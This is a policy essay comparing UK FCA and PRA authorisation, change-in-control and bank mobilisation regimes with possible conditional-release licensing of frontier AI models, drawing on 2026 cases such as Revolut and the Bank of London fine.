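# FCA authorisation and change-in-control approval as models for the conditional release of frontier AI

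## Approval before acting in UK financial law, and the question it raises for AI

In the United Kingdom, a company may not take deposits, sell insurance or manage other people's investments until a public regulator has approved it. This rule comes from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA), the UK's main financial regulation statute. Its core prohibitions have been in force since December 2001. Parliament has amended the Act many times, and a new Financial Services and Markets Bill was before the House of Commons in late November 2026. Several provisions of FSMA are gateways, meaning that they forbid an act until a regulator has approved it.

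When a firm needs a regulator's approval before it acts, the regulator can usually refuse, consent, or consent with conditions, such as a cap on the deposits a new bank may hold. UK law has nothing comparable for the most capable AI systems, whose developers decide when to release them and to whom. These financial approval regimes are one possible model for a law that would make release depend on a regulator's consent. The UK had not enacted such a law by early December 2026, so anyone designing one has to work by analogy from the financial regimes and from published proposals.

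### The two regulators

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. It took over from the Financial Services Authority on 1 April 2013. By its own count, its conduct rules now cover around 35,500 firms. Fees from regulated firms pay for all of its work, and it answers to the Treasury and to Parliament.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of around 1,292 banks, building societies, credit unions, insurers and major investment firms. Its rules require firms to hold enough capital and control their risks, and its supervisors can step in where managers are running a firm unsafely. A bank therefore answers to both the PRA and the FCA, while a small investment adviser deals only with the FCA.

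### Three acts that need approval first

The broadest gateway is the "general prohibition" in section 19 of FSMA. No person may carry on a regulated activity in the UK, or purport to do so, unless they are authorised or exempt. Regulated activities are those on a statutory list, such as accepting deposits or advising on investments. A firm becomes authorised by obtaining a Part 4A permission (named after that part of FSMA), which covers only the activities the regulator has agreed to. To get and keep the permission, the firm must meet minimum standards called the threshold conditions. The regulator can also attach a requirement, which is a duty or ban that applies only to that firm.

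Trading without authorisation is a crime. According to the explanatory note to section 19, agreements made in the course of it may also be unenforceable, so the business may be unable to hold its customers to them. The consequences are milder for an authorised firm that acts outside its permission. Section 20 of FSMA treats that firm as having broken a requirement of its regulator. This is usually not an offence and the contracts usually stand, though in some cases a customer who has lost money can sue. Any licence with terms attached needs a similar distinction between acting without permission and breaking the terms of a permission, because these are different wrongs.

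Buying an authorised firm also requires prior approval. Under section 178, *Obligation to notify the appropriate regulator*, a person who decides to acquire or increase control over an authorised firm must first give written notice to the PRA if the PRA authorised the firm, and to the FCA otherwise. The buyer must then wait for approval, and the FCA has up to 60 working days from a complete notification to decide. "Control" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. A person becomes a controller by passing a legal threshold of shares, votes or influence, and people who act in concert must add their holdings together. Failure to notify is an offence, according to the FCA Handbook's *Requirement to notify a proposed change in control*. Without the approval requirement, an unsuitable person could avoid the general prohibition by buying a firm that was already authorised.

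The last of the three acts is advertising investments. Section 21 of FSMA stops a business from communicating "an invitation or inducement" to engage in investment activity unless the business is authorised or an authorised firm has approved the content. For example, an unauthorised property developer that wants to sell bonds to the public needs an authorised firm to approve the advertisement. In 2023 Parliament added a requirement that the approving firm hold the FCA's permission to approve promotions, known as an approver permission, unless an exemption applies.

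### Frontier models and the ways to release them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer can release it as a hosted service, which users reach over the internet and which runs on computers the developer controls. The developer can also give access only to selected users, or publish open weights, the numerical parameters produced by training, for anyone to download.

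For a regulator, the difference between these forms is how much the developer can take back. The operator of a hosted service can add a safeguard overnight, cut off one customer or switch the model off. If it admits only selected users, it also knows who they are. It can do none of this after publishing the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model and retrain it. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an October 2026 study that tested one safeguard for open-weight biology models, removing dangerous material from the training data. The safeguard was effective, but would not necessarily last once somebody trained the model further.

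Open weights are a problem for stronger models as well as weaker ones. In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

In November 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced two products built on the same model (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations that apply through a verification programme, and it does not have those safeguards, as Gangwar notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026).

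Claude Fable 5, one of an earlier pair of models, had such a safeguard. When a user asked it about certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguard would catch some harmless requests.

### Testing by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a UK government body that tests frontier models, before and after release, by agreement with their developers. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, according to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (2026). Its testers look for dangerous capabilities and for ways around a model's safeguards. Companies use the findings to strengthen those safeguards, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).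 The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Developers gave AISI access voluntarily, so it had no legal power to insist, and it regained access after 17 days. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

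Pre-release testing depends on timing. Even during this short interruption of seventeen days, a developer could have released a model to the British public without AISI having seen it.

A gateway gives a regulator the power to refuse a release or set conditions on it, as well as access to the model. If AISI tests a model and concludes that it is dangerous, it can argue with a developer who disagrees, but it cannot forbid the release or set terms for it. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed this weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Ministers have so far kept to the voluntary approach, although the AI minister declined in August to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office was still asking companies to be transparent and offering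 them AISI's help with independent evaluation (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

### A hold and a permission with conditions

If Parliament gave a regulator power over releases, it could choose between two kinds of power. A hold is a rule or order that stops a release completely until somebody lifts it, after which the release is unrestricted. A permission with conditions is consent to act within stated limits. The regulator can refuse permission at the outset, or grant it and later tighten the limits, relax them or withdraw the permission.

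Suppose a developer finishes a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Hospitals and banks want to use it to repair their systems, and criminals want to use it to break in.

Under a hold, the regulator orders the developer to wait for, say, four months, during which nobody in the UK can use the model, including hospitals. Once the test results satisfy the regulator, it lifts the order and the developer may offer the model to anyone in any form. If somebody finds a way around the safeguards the following month, the regulator can either stop everything again, if the law allows a second order, or leave everything as it is. A second order would achieve very little if the developer had already published the weights.

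Under a permission with conditions, the regulator might let the developer offer the same model to vetted security teams from the first day. The developer would have to run the model on its own computers, keep the weights unpublished and report serious misuse. After two months with no such reports, the regulator would allow public access to a version with safeguards. When the way around those safeguards is discovered in the fifth month, the regulator would suspend public access but let the security teams keep theirs.

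The permission looks plainly better in this example, but the example favours it by assuming that the regulator knew which conditions would contain the danger, could tell whether the developer was keeping to them, and learned of the misuse in time. A regulator needs to know much less to impose a hold, because it can stop a model on the grounds that it does not yet understand the model.

Events in 2026 came close to both a hold and a permission with conditions. Anthropic's earlier Fable and Mythos models were at one point "pulled due to government directives", in Gangwar's words, which was in effect a temporary hold by the US government. The split between Fable and Mythos looks more like a permission with conditions, with one set of limits for the public and another for vetted organisations. It shows that a developer can run one model under two sets of limits at once. But Anthropic chose those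 limits and can change them, whereas under a legal permission a regulator would hold both powers and could also punish a breach.

The question is whether conditional permission suits frontier AI better than a hold on release. UK financial law offers evidence because its regulators have granted conditional permissions for many years, to some firms that later did well and others that collapsed.

### Licensing a firm and licensing a product

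Financial gateways mostly license firms and people, while a rule on AI releases would concern a product, and this difference complicates nearly every point of the comparison. The general prohibition applies to whoever carries on the business, and section 178 applies to whoever wants to own it. The rule on advertising comes closest to product approval, because an authorised firm approves the content of a particular advertisement. But the FCA gives its permission to the firm that approves the advertisement, and does not usually look at the advertisement beforehand.

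A firm is convenient to license because it has managers who can answer questions, money that a regulator can order it to pay, and a business it could lose. A hosted model has such a firm behind it for as long as it runs. With open weights, the regulator can still punish the developer, but the people running the copies may be unknown to both.

Products also change faster than firms do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, followed by Fable 5.1 and, on 9 November, Fable 5.2. A financial firm may keep one permission for decades, but if each model had required its own permission, Anthropic would have needed three in five months, and the regulator would have had to assess each in weeks. A law would also have to define what counts as one product. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so a permission could attach to the weights, to the weights together with their safeguards,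 or to a particular service for a particular group of users.

Geography is a manageable problem, at least for hosted services. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes them as beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach. Financial law handles the same difficulty by looking at where an activity takes place or has its effect. The general prohibition covers regulated activities "in the United Kingdom", wherever the firm comes from, and section 21 of FSMA covers a promotion sent from abroad if it is capable of having an effect in the UK. Parliament could write a similar rule for hosted models, as a condition of serving British users. It could apply the same rule to weights that anyone can download from a foreign server, but a British regulator would have great difficulty enforcing it.

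## Authorising a new financial firm

Suppose six people in Leeds set up a company to advise the public on where to invest their savings. Advising on investments is a regulated activity, so the general prohibition in section 19 of FSMA bars them from taking on a client until the company holds a Part 4A permission. In early 2026, half the new firms in this part of the market waited about eight months or longer for a decision.

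If the company starts trading before it is authorised, it commits an offence. Under section 23 of FSMA, a court can send an offender to prison for up to two years, impose an unlimited fine, or both. Section 400 extends the offence to any officer of the company who agreed to the breach or whose neglect caused it. People who took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence have a defence. The rule on contracts may be a bigger threat to a business that expects many clients. Clients of an unauthorised adviser can demand their money back, with compensation for any loss, and the company can keep the money only if a court finds it just and equitable to allow this.

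### The application

The Leeds company applies to the FCA. A would-be bank or insurer applies to the PRA, which cannot grant permission without the FCA's consent. In both cases the applicant must list each regulated activity it wants to carry on, and the regulator can ask for any further information it reasonably needs.

Most of that information is about plans, because the business usually has not started. In September 2025 the FCA published examples of good applications. LexBlog summarises them under three headings: staff with the right skills and enough capacity, written policies for how the firm will work, and financial resources in proportion to the business.

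Firms can also talk to the FCA before they apply, through its pre-application support service. Use of the service rose by 218 cases, or 247%, after the FCA expanded it, according to *Theme 1*, the FCA's measures of how its work supports growth. Some firms therefore improve or drop weak applications before any official count includes them.

### The threshold conditions

Under section 55B of FSMA, the FCA must ensure that an applicant will meet the threshold conditions and continue to meet them. Schedule 6 to the Act sets out five main conditions for a firm regulated only by the FCA.

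The location of offices is the easiest condition to check. A company formed under UK law must have its head office and any registered office in the UK. The Leeds founders could not move the real management to Dubai and keep their permission.

The FCA must also be able to supervise the firm effectively. It considers how complicated the business and its products are, and whether the firm's owners or sister companies would hinder this supervision. For example, a parent company in a country with strict secrecy laws might be unable to answer the FCA's questions.

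The condition on appropriate resources covers people and systems as well as money. An adviser with plenty of capital would still fail the condition if it planned to sell pension advice and nobody on its staff understood pensions.

To be suitable, a firm must be "fit and proper". The FCA asks whether its managers are honest and competent, whether the firm has been open with the regulator, and whether criminals could easily use it to launder money.

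The business model condition, which dates from 2013, allows the FCA to object to how a firm intends to make money, even if the people running it are honest and capable. The FCA might object to the Leeds company if its forecasts showed that it could cover its costs only by persuading every client to switch funds once a year.

Apart from the rule on offices, the statute sets no clear threshold for meeting these conditions. The FCA has to judge a future business from forecasts and CVs. A regulator of AI releases would have an advantage because its staff could test the finished model, but they would still have to guess how people would use it.

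The condition on effective supervision gives a gateway one of the advantages of a hold, because the regulator can stop something it does not yet understand. If the FCA cannot see how it would supervise an applicant, it refuses the application without having to prove that the applicant would cause harm.

### Limitations and requirements

The FCA can grant less than the applicant asked for. Under section 55E, it can approve some activities and leave out others, or describe an activity more narrowly than the applicant did. If the Leeds company asked to advise on investments and to manage them, it might get permission only to advise.

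The FCA can also write a limitation into the description of an activity. The company's permission might cover advising on investments, but only for professional clients. The company could then advise a pension fund but not a retired teacher.

A requirement under section 55L applies to the whole firm, can cover its unregulated activities, and can expire on a set date. The FCA might forbid the Leeds company to hold clients' money, or make it send in accounts every month for its first year. The PRA has a similar power over banks and insurers.

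The FCA can address a concern about the type of customer by placing a limitation on the activity. It needs a requirement when the concern is the firm's finances or record-keeping, because rewording the activity would not help. In the earlier example of an AI model that finds flaws in software, the restriction to vetted security teams would be a limitation, and the duty to report misuse would be a requirement.

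Under section 55X of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a regulator that wants to refuse an application must give the applicant a warning notice and later a decision notice. It must do the same if it wants to narrow an activity, limit it or attach a requirement without the applicant's agreement. An applicant that accepts the condition can generally avoid this procedure by amending its application to ask for the narrower permission, so many of the conditions that new firms start with were probably negotiated.

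### Refusal, appeal and withdrawal

The regulator uses a warning notice to tell the applicant what it proposes to do and why. The applicant then has at least 14 days to respond. If the response does not change the regulator's mind, the regulator issues a decision notice. The applicant then has 28 days to refer the case to the Upper Tribunal, a court that hears challenges to the decisions of public bodies.

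The Tribunal can consider evidence that the FCA never saw, but it cannot grant a Part 4A permission itself. It either dismisses the case or sends it back to the FCA, which must decide again in line with the Tribunal's findings. The firm stays unauthorised in the meantime, so it loses months of business even if its appeal succeeds.

Most applicants in trouble do not get that far, because they can withdraw. Section 55V of FSMA allows an applicant to withdraw by written notice at any time before the regulator decides. On that wording, an applicant can still withdraw after receiving a warning notice. The Leeds founders could read the FCA's reasons for proposing to refuse them, withdraw the next day, and never receive a refusal.

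Both sides have reasons to prefer this. The FCA usually publishes its final refusals, and a firm would have to explain one to investors and to any regulator it approached later. The FCA avoids the work of a formal decision and the risk of losing in the Tribunal.

### The deadlines and the plan to shorten them

Section 55V also requires a regulator to decide a complete application within six months of receiving it, and an incomplete one within twelve. If a complete application concerns only insurance distribution, such as selling or arranging policies, the limit is three months. Where one regulator needs the other's consent, both must decide within the same period.

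If the FCA received a complete application from the Leeds company on 1 January, it would have until the end of June to decide. If the last missing document arrived on 1 April, the deadline would be the end of September. If that document never arrived, the FCA would have to decide by the end of December and would probably refuse.

An applicant gains very little when the regulator misses a deadline. Section 55V does not approve an application because the decision is late, so the general prohibition continues to apply. The applicant could ask the High Court to order the regulator to decide, but the decision might still be a refusal. The buyer of an existing firm is in a stronger position, because it is approved automatically if the regulator runs out of time.

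The rule for new firms is the safer one to copy for a product that might be dangerous, because an overworked regulator would delay releases rather than let them through unexamined. But the rule also gives the regulator less reason to hurry.

The six- and twelve-month limits date from the original *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports that the Treasury consulted in July 2025 on cutting them to four and ten months, and confirmed the cut on 12 May 2026. The new limits are in the Financial Services and Markets Bill. According to UK Parliament records, the Bill was still in committee on 27 November, so the existing deadlines still applied.

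The FCA has also promised some faster times voluntarily, which it can miss without breaking the law. These are easy to confuse with the planned legal deadlines because the FCA already measures its performance against both and calls both "new targets". An applicant whose complete application had been waiting for five months in November 2026 had waited longer than the FCA's new target, but had no legal complaint. The table below combines Baker McKenzie's list with one from the FCA, which marks each target as statutory or voluntary.

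| Application | Legal deadline, late November 2026 | Deadline in the Bill | FCA's voluntary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firm, complete | 6 months | 4 months | None |
| New firm, incomplete | 12 months | 10 months | None |
| Change to an existing permission, complete | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months if the new activity is close to the existing business |
| Change to an existing permission, incomplete | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months if the new activity is close to the existing business |
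| Senior manager | 3 months | 2 months | At least half within 35 days |
| Payment or e-money firm, complete | 3 months | No change | 3 months |
| Payment or e-money firm, incomplete | 12 months | No change | 10 months |

*KPIs and metrics for authorisations processes* (2025), a letter to the Chancellor from the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, sets out the voluntary targets. It also warns against making the legal deadlines too tight, because applicants often use the time to fix problems or finish raising capital. If the FCA cannot wait for them, it may have to start the refusal process more often.

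An AI regulator with a short deadline would face the same difficulty. It might have to refuse a model whose safeguards needed another month of work, or approve it under conditions its staff had not had time to think through.

### How quickly the FCA decides

The FCA decided 1,172 applications from new firms in the year to March 2026, 23 of them after the legal deadline. According to the FCA, it decided 98% on time, up from 96.6% the year before and 95.9% the year before that.

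The regulator often quotes a higher figure, 99%, but this covers every type of authorisation. Between January and March 2026, new firms accounted for only 310 of the roughly 7,000 cases it closed. Most of the others concerned individual staff or the agents of payment companies, and such cases are usually much simpler.

The planned deadlines would be harder to meet. The FCA's *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26* show that 24 of those 310 decisions took longer than the planned limits of four and ten months, while only five missed the existing ones. The FCA aims to decide 95% of cases within the planned limits and managed 92.3%. Its *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) describes work to build AI into parts of the authorisation process so that staff can review applications faster and concentrate on the riskier ones.

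The median new firm waited 138 days. A quarter of applicants had a decision within 105 days, and another quarter waited at least 183 days. The median for April to June 2025 was 111 days, according to Wiles in *FCA publishes authorisations metrics Q1 2025/26*. The typical wait had grown by almost four weeks, even though the FCA met its legal deadline slightly more often. A different mix of applicants could explain the change, since waits vary a great deal between types of business.

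In early 2026, the median wait was 124 days for firms seeking a limited permission for consumer credit, a simpler type of licence. It was 170 days in insurance and 209 for wholesale firms, which deal mainly with other businesses. In consumer investments, the Leeds company's sector, the median was 241 days, and about four in ten decisions missed the planned limits.

These times would be far too long for frontier models, given how often they are released. If Anthropic had applied for permission on the day it launched Fable 5 and waited 138 days, it would have received an answer only two weeks before it launched Fable 5.2.

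The FCA's figures also help in assessing a complaint about how it counts. In *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, Salem and Borley (2026) argue that both regulators call applications "incomplete" to give themselves more time, whether or not the label is warranted. They add that the FCA sometimes treats an application as never received, on the grounds that it lacks the minimum information.

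Whether the FCA labels an application complete or incomplete makes a large difference. About 77 of the 310 applicants in early 2026 waited around six months or longer, yet only five of the 310 decisions were late. The FCA must therefore have treated around 70 applications as incomplete when they arrived, so the six-month limit protects applicants less than it appears to. The figures do not show whether the missing documents mattered or whether the applicants were slow to send them.

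Elapsed time is a better measure because the FCA counts it from the day an application arrives, complete or not. But it might not count applications it treats as never received. A law that set deadlines for AI approvals would need to define a complete application, and preferably let someone other than the regulator settle disputes over completeness.

### "Minded to approve" letters

The FCA sends some applicants a "minded to approve" letter, telling them that it expects to grant permission once they have dealt with specific outstanding points, such as raising capital. Founders can show the letter to investors who would otherwise hesitate to fund a company that might never open.

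Lexis+ reports that Sheree Howard, the FCA's head of authorisations, mentioned these decisions in a January 2026 speech as one way the regulator supports applicants.

A firm that started trading with only the letter would break the general prohibition, because the letter is not an authorisation. It is useful because the applicant learns exactly what remains to be done, while the regulator can still refuse. An AI developer could use a similar letter to plan a launch, although commercial pressure on the regulator might grow once the developer had told its investors about it.

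### Few refusals, many withdrawals

The FCA approves most applications, and unsuccessful ones are more likely to be withdrawn than refused. Applicants withdrew 389 applications in 2025/26, down from 809 two years earlier. These figures alone do not show how difficult it is to get authorisation.

But some withdrawals are effectively refusals. Would-be asset managers withdrew 40 applications between September 2024 and September 2025 because of poor or incomplete information, according to MLex's *UK asset managers see best practices to get watchdog's authorization* (2026). The FCA said common faults in applications included business models that put clients at unacceptably high risk. A firm that withdraws after hearing that objection has failed a threshold condition, but it is not counted among the refusals. Other firms withdraw for reasons unrelated to the regulator, such as losing an investor.

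A strict regulator can also refuse few applications because weak firms stop applying. The figures for cryptoasset firms, which register with the FCA under a separate regime, are small but show how hard it can be to interpret a fall in refusals. Rejections fell from nine to one in a year, while approvals more than doubled to 13. City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance* takes this as a sign of a friendlier regulator. But applications fell from 27 to 22, and the article suggests that the earlier rejections may have put some firms off. Both explanations could be partly true.

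The halving of withdrawals is just as hard to interpret, because the totals do not show whether applicants improved or the FCA lowered its standard. The FCA credits clearer guidance and more contact with firms before they apply, which fits the growth of its pre-application service. But withdrawals would also have fallen if the FCA had started to accept applications it used to discourage, and ministers were pressing it in these years to support economic growth.

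Better evidence would include how many applicants withdrew after a warning notice, how many accepted a narrower permission than they wanted, and how many approved firms later harmed their customers. The last is the most important, although it also depends on how well the FCA supervises firms after authorising them.

Another problem with withdrawals is that the public seldom learns the reasons for them. When the FCA refuses a firm and publishes its reasons, other applicants can learn from the case and critics can challenge the decision. If AI developers could withdraw in the same way, a regulator might keep a dangerous model off the market without other developers finding out what was wrong with it.

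## Letting new firms start under restrictions

Some firms that fail to get authorised are honest and competent but not yet ready to operate. A new bank needs money for staff and computer systems, and a "minded to approve" letter may not persuade investors to provide it. UK regulators can also authorise the bank early and keep its business very small until it has finished preparing, which is the closest thing in financial law to the staged release of an AI model.

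### Bank mobilisation

Regulators call this stage mobilisation, or "authorisation with restrictions". The bank gets a Part 4A permission and appears on the public register, but it may accept no more than £50,000 in total deposits across all its customers, according to the Bank of England's guidance of March 2026.

Mobilisation is optional. Many start-ups have chosen it, according to the Bank of England's *How banks are authorised in the UK*. An international bank opening a British subsidiary may already have the money and systems it needs, and can skip the stage.

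A bank in mobilisation has to meet the threshold conditions from its first day, but it can finish some of the work later.

| | On entering mobilisation | On leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan | Complete | Complete |
| Capital | Enough for the restricted stage | Enough for full trading |
| Leadership | Chair, chief executive and one other executive | All key senior managers, and usually at least two independent directors |
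| IT systems | An outline of how the bank will build and test them | Complete |
| Policies and procedures | Planned, ideally with some early drafts | Complete |
| Plan for recovering from a crisis | Nearly complete | Complete, with an analysis of how the bank could close while still solvent |

The regulators therefore judge the business plan and the people in charge before they authorise the bank, and leave until later the problems that a bank can usually fix with money and time. A bank that changes its strategy substantially during mobilisation may have to apply again.

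Mobilisation should last no more than 12 months, and the bank must apply to have the cap removed at least three months before the end. The regulators usually need three months or more to assess the application, and the law gives them six if it is complete. A bank that applied after nine months could therefore wait until the fifteenth month for a decision, even if the regulators met their legal deadline. In the Bank of England's experience, new banks often underestimate how long they will spend in mobilisation, especially on building and testing IT systems.

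### Leaving mobilisation

The PRA and FCA give each bank a list of conditions in its authorisation letter. The bank sends them regular progress reports, monthly board papers and evidence that it has met each condition. If the regulators discover a new problem in the meantime, such as a weak board, the bank must fix that too. Before the regulators lift the cap, they must be satisfied that the bank will continue to meet the threshold conditions and its financial requirements once the cap is gone.

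Recognise Bank's exit from its deposit restrictions was uneventful. The PRA lifted them after the bank's parent company agreed to sell another business and raised new capital. The bank was then about to launch its savings accounts, according to City AM's *Recognise Bank given green light to become UK's newest bank*.

The Bank of London's exit from mobilisation went badly wrong. RegAlert's *PRA fines The Bank of London and Oplyse Holdings £2m* (2026) reproduces the PRA's account from its final notice, the document in which it announces a penalty. When the PRA authorised the bank in October 2021, it required proof that the bank could run for a full year after mobilisation without raising more capital. That meant £38 million, made up of £19 million for the basic capital requirement, £2.1 million as a safety margin, and £16.9 million for the loss the bank expected in its first year of full trading.

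The bank responded to the conditions in July 2022, nine months after authorisation. In January 2023 the PRA agreed to lift the cap once it had seen a bank statement, a record of the new shares and the minutes of the board meeting that approved them. A senior executive sent a statement from an account at the bank's lawyers instead of one from the bank's own account. The PRA accepted the evidence, and the bank left mobilisation on 3 February, after almost 16 months.

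The bank was still £21.5 million short of the capital it needed, and £20.5 million of that arrived only on 28 February. Until then, managers said the bank was in "self-mobilisation", which the PRA considered a way to avoid reporting the shortfall. Investigators also found that a statement showing £10 million for the parent company was forged.

The PRA fined the bank and its parent £2 million in March 2026, three years after the bank left mobilisation. It thought the conduct warranted a £12 million fine, but the companies showed that paying that much would cause them serious financial hardship.

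The condition was precise and sensible, but the PRA relied on documents from the bank when it could have asked the bank's lawyers or investors to confirm the payments directly. A regulator that relaxed the limits on an AI model because of the developer's own test results would run a similar risk.

If a bank never meets its conditions, the regulators may take away its authorisation, or the bank may ask them to cancel it. The regulators can allow extra time when the delay is outside the bank's control, though they normally don't. The limit seems fairly flexible in practice, since the Bank of London took 16 months and Revolut took longer still.

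### Revolut

Revolut is a London company whose app lets people hold, spend and exchange money. It applied for a UK banking licence in early 2021 and received one, with restrictions, in July 2024.

Revolut's application took about three and a half years, far longer than the 12 months the law allows even for an incomplete application. Its accounts were one difficulty. In 2023 its auditor reported that it could not fully verify about three-quarters of the company's 2021 revenue.

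Revolut then spent about 20 months in mobilisation and won full approval in March 2026. Martin (2026), in *Revolut Secures Full UK Banking Licence After 5-Year Battle*, describes the whole process as one five-year struggle.

The regulators do not normally publish the conditions they set for each bank, so outsiders cannot be sure why the second stage took so long. Unfinished IT, the usual cause of delay, is an unlikely explanation for a company that already ran a popular app. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay to the PRA's doubts about whether Revolut's risk controls had kept up with its rapid growth abroad. If the reports were right, the PRA was using mobilisation to make a large international group improve its controls, although the PRA's guidance describes the stage as suitable mainly for start-ups.

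Revolut could survive the wait because the £50,000 cap applied only to its new bank, which was a very small part of its business. Its UK customers, who numbered around nine million in July 2024, kept using the app as before through a separate company that had permission to issue electronic money. Such a company must keep customers' money apart from its own and may not lend it out, and the UK's deposit insurance scheme does not cover the balances. Revolut started moving customers to the bank after it had full approval, and was still doing so in August 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Revolut switches customers to bank accounts*).

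A start-up with no other income might have run out of money in those 20 months. An established AI developer would be more like Revolut, because it could keep selling its older models while a regulator restricted a new one. A long restricted stage would therefore harm the developer less, but the regulator might also feel less pressure to finish.

### Provisional licences

Banks can use mobilisation, and insurers have their own version. A firm regulated only by the FCA, such as the Leeds advice company, has no equivalent. Before it takes on its first client, it must show that it will meet the threshold conditions indefinitely.

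The government plans to offer new firms a provisional licence. Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, proposed the idea after ministers asked regulators for ways to support economic growth. HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) describes how the licence would work.

The licence is for new firms, particularly those with an unusual business model, that want to carry on an activity the FCA already regulates. It would not be available to a firm that already has a Part 4A permission and wants to add another activity, or to a firm whose whole industry is coming under regulation for the first time.

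The Treasury also expects the FCA to turn away products whose harms take a long time to appear. It gives the example of pension advice, where a client might discover a mistake only years after the licence had ended. The Leeds company could face the same objection if it recommended long-term investments. A firm offering three-month loans would be a better candidate, since it could lend the money, collect the repayments and find out how many borrowers had struggled, all before the licence ended.

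An applicant would still have to meet the threshold conditions, but only for the period of the licence. It would need enough money and staff for those months, and could use that time to recruit senior managers, build its systems and finish its policies. The FCA would ask for less information at the start, leaving much of the detail until the firm applied for full authorisation. It would require the same honesty and cooperation as it does now, and the applicant would also have to show that it could close in an orderly way.

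In return, the firm would accept limits on the amount and type of business it did. The FCA might cap the number or value of its transactions, or forbid contracts that would outlast the licence. The Treasury's paper gives no figure comparable to the £50,000 for banks. The FCA would supervise the firm more closely than a similar fully authorised firm, and could use all its usual powers against it.

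The FCA could learn much more from a provisional licence than regulators learn from mobilisation, depending on where it set these limits. A bank with £50,000 of deposits hardly trades, so the PRA and FCA have to judge it mainly on plans, tests and paperwork. A provisional lender might serve several hundred customers, and the FCA would see its complaints and bad debts before deciding whether to let it grow. But those first customers would be dealing with a firm that had not yet shown it could meet the full standard.

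The Treasury proposed that the licence last no more than 18 months. A firm that had not received full authorisation by then would lose its permission, stop its regulated activities and wind down any products still running. In exceptional cases, the FCA could extend the licence if the firm had applied in good time and answered the FCA's questions but was still waiting for a decision.

If the regulator's decision is late, the firm carries on within the same limits until it gets an answer. This is a good way to handle the delay because the regulator's backlog neither forces the firm to close nor gives it full approval by default.

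According to UK Parliament records, a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the legal basis is in clauses 29 and 30 of the Financial Services and Markets Bill. The Bill allows up to two years, which is longer than the period in the Treasury's paper, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026). The extra months may be meant to allow for extensions. Much of the detail will come later. The FCA would make rules on which activities qualify, and the Treasury could add to the scheme by regulations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Delivering The Leeds Reforms (And More)* (2026).

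The Bill was still before Parliament in late November 2026, so no firm had held a provisional licence. It was too early to say how many provisionally licensed firms would reach full authorisation or how their first customers would fare.

### Businesses that are already operating

When Parliament brings an industry under regulation, the firms already in it have customers on the day the law takes effect. If the general prohibition applied to them immediately, they would have to stop trading until the FCA had dealt with their applications. A temporary permission lets them continue in the meantime.

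Buy-now-pay-later lenders, which let shoppers split the price of a purchase into interest-free instalments, are a recent example. FCA regulation of this lending began on 15 July 2026. An existing lender could register with the FCA before that date and receive a temporary permission. It then had six months to apply for full authorisation, and could keep lending while it waited for a decision. From the first day it had to follow the FCA's rules, including those on checking whether borrowers can afford to repay. A lender that had not registered needed full authorisation before it could make such loans.

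Under temporary permissions, the FCA therefore knows which firms are in the market and has power over them, but it has not yet judged whether they meet its standards. It can shorten this period by taking applications early. The FCA opened applications for cryptoasset firms about a year before their new regime begins in October 2027 (Professional Adviser, *FCA crypto gateway opens as regulator moves towards full supervisory framework*, 2026), so it can decide some cases before the regime starts.

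Many models would also already be in use when a law on frontier AI began. Parliament could give hosted models a temporary permission if their developers registered them, agreed to report serious misuse and applied for full permission by a set date. This would achieve much less for open weights, since nobody can recall them. Developers might also hurry to release models before the law began. Parliament could discourage this by giving temporary permission only to models that were available when ministers announced the law.

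### Why a restricted start works in finance

Regulators can cap deposits because deposits are easy to count. The bank knows each day how much it holds, and can refuse any payment that would take it over the £50,000 cap. The cap also limits the harm, since depositors cannot lose more than £50,000 between them if the bank collapses. A developer could count the users of an AI model just as easily, but a cap on users would not limit the harm in the same way, because a single user might do enormous damage.

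Firms may report false figures, as the Bank of London did. But money usually leaves a record in someone else's accounts, and the PRA's investigators eventually established the day the missing £20.5 million arrived.

The regulators can also close a small financial firm without much disruption. The PRA expects new banks, including those in mobilisation, to prepare for recovery from a crisis, closure while still solvent, and resolution, the official process for dealing with a failing bank. A bank that gives up during mobilisation has few deposits to repay before it hands back its permission. The proposed ban on long-term business would similarly limit disruption when a provisional licence ran out, because few customers would still depend on the firm. Most of the loss would fall on the investors, who knew when they invested that the firm might never open fully.

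## Approving a new owner, and the Link Group takeover

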